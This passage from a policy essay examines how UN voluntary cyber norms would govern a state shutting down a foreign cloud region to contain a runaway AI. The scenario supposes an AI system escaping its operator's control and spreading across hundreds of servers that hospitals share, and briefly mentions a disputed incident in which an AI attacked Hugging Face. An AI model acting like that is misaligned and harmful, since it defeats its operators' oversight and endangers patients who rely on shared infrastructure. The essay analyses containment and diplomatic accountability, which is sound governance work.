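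Governments should also separate the people who coordinate the response from those who disable the machines. In paragraph 68, the experts suggested rules that distinguish response teams' functions from other government functions. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* gives intelligence gathering and law enforcement as examples of purposes outside the teams' intended role. Compelling a company to close a data centre is closer to law enforcement than to technical help. In the host state, a minister could issue the order and the provider's engineers could carry it out, while the response team kept hospitals and foreign teams informed. In the acting state, an agency other than the response team should handle any operation abroad, and it should not have access to what foreign teams have shared in confidence.

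This is harder for small states. Dominioni and Hinkel note that a few countries have only one response team, which may employ the only people able to isolate an AI. Arrangements also differ between larger countries. AUSCERT, an Australian response team, describes governance models as "highly varied" in *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026). A small state could use its team for technical work at home and ask the provider or another government to deal with servers abroad.

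### Official roles in AI emergencies

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI incident response to existing doctrine to limit the effects on critical services "if systems fail" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). That wording is broad enough to include a runaway AI.

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has run two exercises on AI security incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, the second tested a draft playbook for cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The main objectives were to explore information sharing and examine how companies respond. This coordinating role is compatible with norm (k) and does not include the power to disable a data centre.

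The Software Engineering Institute created an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (2023) describes the team's job as analysing and responding to security incidents involving AI, including in defence and other important infrastructure. The team was meant to address risks from improper use and deliberate misuse, so handling a system acting outside its operator's control would be a somewhat different task.

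Political officials would probably decide whether to shut down a region. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the White House has a central coordinating role under a recent executive order and a national security memorandum. Having officials make this decision would fit norm (k) well if they left the response team to warn everyone affected, but badly if they told the team which foreign governments not to warn.

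## How much the norms restrain states in practice

The norms are voluntary, and no UN body can punish a minister's decision to tell the national response team not to warn a neighbouring country's hospitals. In an AI emergency, the norms matter only if the government wants to follow them or worries about what other governments will say afterwards. Since 2015 they have had little visible effect on secret operations against other countries' infrastructure. They may matter more to a government that shuts down a whole cloud region, because it could hardly keep the shutdown secret.

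### Operations against infrastructure since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The charges relied on American criminal law, which does not depend on the UN norms, and the officers do not appear to have stood trial. Fighting was already under way in eastern Ukraine, so the attack is weak evidence of how countries at peace behave.

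In 2020, ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that wanted governments to promise never to attack infrastructure, cited continuing reports that states or their proxies were targeting energy grids, water management and transport. Its adviser Paul Meyer wondered whether foreign ministries were endorsing norms that their countries' military or intelligence agencies then broke. Meyer (2026) later wrote that states had frequently "honoured in the breach" the norms they agreed to, citing the apparently widespread practice of placing malware in an adversary's power grids, transport controls and water systems.

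Meyer does not count these operations, and no one can count the operations that agencies called off because of the norms. Dormant malware is also not a clear violation of norm (f), which covers damage and impairment but not preparation for them. Meyer's point about divided governments still applies to AI. The diplomats who know the norms may be absent when security officials decide to close a data centre, so a government should include its foreign ministry in emergency exercises.

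Accusations over dormant malware have led mostly to counter-accusations. On 17 February 2025 the United States told the OEWG that China had positioned itself inside critical infrastructure networks in America and elsewhere to threaten civilians with the loss of essential services. China responded by asking whether the United States could promise that it had never done the same. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection of expert comments from a British defence think tank, quotes the exchange, and the American passage it quotes does not name a norm. The United States raised the practice again that July, but the OEWG's final report left it out for lack of consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025).

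France invoked the norms in April 2025 when it accused Russian military intelligence of cyber operations, the first time it had publicly attributed such operations to another state. RUSI notes that Czechia has also cited norm violations when attributing an operation. These statements have not visibly changed Russia's behaviour. On 13 July 2026, Romania, other EU members and allies condemned hostile activities by groups under Russian control. Eight days later, Romania told the UN that these activities were part of a "well-established pattern".

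ICT4Peace has proposed two remedies, neither of which governments have adopted so far. States would review one another's cyber operations abroad, much as the Human Rights Council periodically reviews each country's record, and an independent network of organisations would check claims about who was responsible for an attack.

### Why governments still argue over the wording

Louise Marie Hurel, one of the RUSI contributors, thinks that critics who expect the UN to stop attacks misunderstand how its diplomacy works. Each agreed text becomes a reference for later ones, and governments gradually develop a common language for what they expect of each other. By this standard the norms have done well. All UN members reaffirmed them in July 2025, and the General Assembly endorsed the outcome without a vote on 1 December 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*. Cuba still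 partly dissents, and told the UN in July 2026 that norms written by small expert groups "do not enjoy universal acceptance".

The negotiations also suggest that governments think the norms have some force. In 2025 Russia and Iran objected to a passage saying that states should use commercial hacking tools in line with the UN framework. Digital Watch reports that they feared it would make voluntary norms look legally binding. The delegations also dropped a sentence saying that conduct inconsistent with the framework undermines international peace. Governments would have little reason to resist such sentences if they expected nobody to quote them.

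An emergency shutdown would also be harder to keep secret than the operations in the sceptics' examples. An agency that hides malware in a power grid hopes that nobody will notice, and can deny involvement if somebody does. A government that closes a cloud region to stop an AI probably needs the provider's help, will want other countries to look for further copies, and has to tell somebody when it is safe to reconnect. It will therefore have to explain its actions, and other governments can use the norms as a list of things to ask about.

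The norms are voluntary, and they would not stop a government from ordering the shutdown if it was convinced that an AI was about to kill thousands of people. They are more likely to influence how it acts, for example whether it tries to isolate the 400 servers first or calls the third state before closing the region. This is a prediction, since no government has yet faced the choice.

### What the acting state would have to explain

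Under norm (b), both the host state and the third state in the scenario should weigh the context and consequences of an incident before responding, and consider how hard it can be to establish who was responsible.

At a meeting in July 2026, the European Union described how it responds to cyber incidents, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). National cyber agencies and EU bodies, including the EU's intelligence analysts, first build a shared picture of the incident. The 27 governments can then agree on a response, such as diplomatic measures or a public accusation. The response should be proportionate to factors including the scope, scale, duration and intensity of the incident's impact.

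No UN document sets out what a government should say after disabling an AI in another country. The following outline is an inference from norm (b) and the EU's criteria.

The acting state should first admit that it carried out the shutdown, so that the third state does not retaliate against the wrong country. It should then give figures the host can check, including how many servers it shut down, for how long, and how many of them the AI occupied. The hospitals would have to report how many operations they postponed and how many patients they transferred, and the acting state should publish those figures even if they are embarrassing.

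The acting state will find it harder to show that no narrower measure would have worked. The best evidence would come from the provider's records, which could show when engineers started looking for the AI's servers and how many they found. If they had already isolated 380 of the 400 servers, the state would have to explain why the last twenty justified closing everything else. It should also say when it asked the host for help and what answer it got. Any forecast of what the AI would have done should include the uncertainty, because other governments will be suspicious of a prediction that justifies the state's own actions.

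The explanation should include the legal basis too, because a good answer under norm (b) does not replace consent or a plea of necessity.

A short notice should reach the host and the third state within minutes, and the full account could follow within days. The proposed British shutdown power would have given ministers seven days to report to Parliament, which also seems reasonable for reports to other governments. Some of the evidence will be secret, or will describe weaknesses that another AI or a criminal could exploit. ICT4Peace designed its independent network to check who was behind an attack, but a similar group could examine confidential evidence that there was a runaway AI and publish only its conclusion.

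### The dispute over new rules

States could also agree before an emergency on what they expect of each other, but they have disagreed for years about whether to write new rules. At the July 2026 meeting, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that shares this aim. Cuba said voluntary norms were only an "intermediary step" towards a binding instrument, because carrying them out depends on each government's political will.

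The Pacific Islands Forum, South Korea and Portugal gave priority to carrying out the eleven existing norms. Vanuatu called for "observance, not expansion" and asked other governments to affirm that the norms protect the disaster warning and relief systems on which its 83 islands depend. Botswana considered the debate over adding norms secondary, since many developing countries lack the technical capacity to protect their infrastructure whatever the rules are. Brazil thought states could apply the existing norms and also add new ones, as long as all states agree.

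China asked for new norms on several subjects, including AI and critical infrastructure. It wanted some kind of barrier around frontier (the most capable) AI models to guard against security and geopolitical risks. On infrastructure, according to the English interpretation, China said that states "should not use cyber means to damage other countries' critical infrastructure". This wording omits norm (f)'s reference to international law. If states adopted it, a government could no longer argue from the norm's wording that it does not cover a lawful emergency shutdown. But this was an interpreter's version of a speech, and China may not have meant to drop the qualification.

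In the debate on threats, Pakistan went further and called for clear international commitments that health care, energy and water must remain "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict". This is close to the complete ban that campaigners proposed during the pandemic, and it would be hard to reconcile with shutting down a cloud region that hospitals use. However, neither Pakistan nor China was discussing such a shutdown.

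Unlike a norm, a treaty could oblige host states to give themselves shutdown powers, and it could provide a way to settle claims for harm to patients. But it would take years to negotiate, and a country with many large data centres might not join. Guidance on the existing norms would be quicker, though a government could ignore it.

### The unfinished checklist

Such guidance could go in the voluntary checklist, a draft list of practical actions for carrying out each norm. The OEWG's chair proposed it in 2025 as an annex to the final report. Delegations left it out, apparently as part of a compromise over how the report should refer to new norms (Stimson Center, 2025). Digital Watch found that many delegations were disappointed because they thought the checklist would help governments put the norms into practice. Under the report, the Global Mechanism is to finish the draft.

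In July 2026 the EU proposed treating the checklist as a "living document", and the Netherlands wanted governments to use it to report voluntarily on their progress. South Korea, Italy and South Africa wanted to finalise it. Thailand told the meeting that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, had already completed its own checklist. The UN version still appears to be a draft.

Nobody seems to have suggested adding AI emergencies to the checklist, but it could ask whether a government has the legal power to isolate an AI system in a data centre, whether it knows which foreign hospitals depend on its largest cloud regions, and who would call those hospitals. A government that could not answer these questions well would at least know where to start. The questions create no new norm, so states that oppose new norms could accept them.

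### What the Global Mechanism did in 2026

The Global Mechanism held its first meeting on 30 and 31 March 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. Much of the meeting dealt with procedure. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia, Iran, China and others insisted that all states approve the leaders of the new thematic groups, while a larger number of states were content to let the chair appoint them. Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Sudan asked for the UN framework to be applied to concrete scenarios, which would be more useful to this subject than the debate over procedure.

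The first full session followed from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) records that delegations were worried about disruption to data centres, undersea cables and satellites. They discussed AI mainly as something that makes attacks faster and easier. Some asked the Mechanism not to duplicate AI governance work done elsewhere in the UN. This division of labour could leave AI shutdowns unaddressed, because the people discussing AI and the cyber diplomats may each regard them as a matter for the other group.

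López is in a good position to prevent that, since she also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), from the EU-backed research project EU Cyber Direct, argues that autonomous AI strains "norms written for human-directed conduct". It also warns that a shared chair will not bring the two processes together unless states plan for it. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) begins to examine how lessons from cyber norms might carry over to AI in armed forces. Military AI is a different problem from a commercial system that escapes its operator, but the host state's duty to help and the acting state's duty to explain would be relevant to both.

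The two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026 to discuss the protection of critical infrastructure. Australia and Egypt lead the group on new threats and technologies affecting infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on the capacities states need to protect it. South Africa asked the first group to discuss norms (f), (g) and (h), and Malawi agreed. Nigeria supported discussing the norms through scenarios. A runaway AI on hosting that hospitals share would be a good scenario for the first group, although no state appears to have proposed it.

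Diplomats would need engineers to tell them whether a provider can find 400 servers in a region of 50,000. Yet EU Cyber Direct reports that individual states objected to 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part in the Mechanism, without having to give a reason. The chair has since set up a pool of experts for the thematic groups, which may provide some of the missing expertise. Russia has also proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to help developing countries, and one of them could rehearse the calls between an acting state, a host and a third state.

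### An express emergency exception

States could add an exception to norm (f). No government appears to have proposed one, so the arguments for and against it are inferences from how the norms work. An exception might allow a state to disable shared hosting when an AI threatens many lives and no narrower step would stop it. As conditions, it might require the state to warn hospitals that use the hosting beforehand, if possible, and to publish its reasons within a week.

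The exception would help officials who know that they must act but fear being accused of attacking hospitals, by giving them conditions to check that were written without time pressure. It might also protect patients better than the present text, since none of the norms expressly provides that an acting state should warn a foreign hospital. It would also show a host state what other governments might do if it refused to act.

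As with any emergency shutdown, a government could use the exception as a pretext. Cuba complained in July that states already make false, politically motivated accusations about cyberattacks to justify hostile actions. No tribunal would automatically examine a claim that a rival's AI had escaped, and even honest investigators can disagree about an AI's behaviour, as METR and OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

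An exception for lawful emergency shutdowns would add nothing, because the norms already do not restrict lawful conduct, and it might imply that every other kind of lawful emergency action is now forbidden. An exception for unlawful shutdowns would give political approval to illegal acts, including acts that seriously harm patients in a third state. Governments would presumably then ask for exceptions of their own, perhaps to counter terrorism or disinformation.

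The negotiations would also be difficult. The Mechanism works by consensus, so any state could block the exception or demand something in return. Reopening norm (f) could weaken the protection hospitals already have. In the 2025 talks the United States and Israel warned against concentrating on the risks of new technologies, while China now wants norms for frontier models. Meyer notes that the first conference to review the Mechanism's work is provisionally set for 2031. AI systems will have changed a great deal by then.

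It would be better for states to agree on how to carry out an emergency shutdown and leave the question of when one is permitted to existing law. States would promise to contact the host and any third state they know to be affected, try the narrowest step that could work, give hospitals as much warning as possible, and explain their actions afterwards. They would also ask providers to keep activity logs outside the affected region. A government could still lie about a runaway AI, but it would have to account for logs it did not control.

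This would leave a state that acts in good faith less certain of its position than an exception would. The state might save a hundred hospitals and still face criticism for cutting off seventeen. That drawback seems acceptable, because a government that expects criticism has a reason to look harder for the 400 servers.

In July Colombia invited states to publish how they interpret and apply particular norms. A country that hosts large cloud regions could say what it would do if another government reported a runaway AI on servers there, how quickly it would answer, and how it would warn foreign hospitals. A country able to disable servers abroad could say what it would try before doing so and what evidence it would release afterwards.
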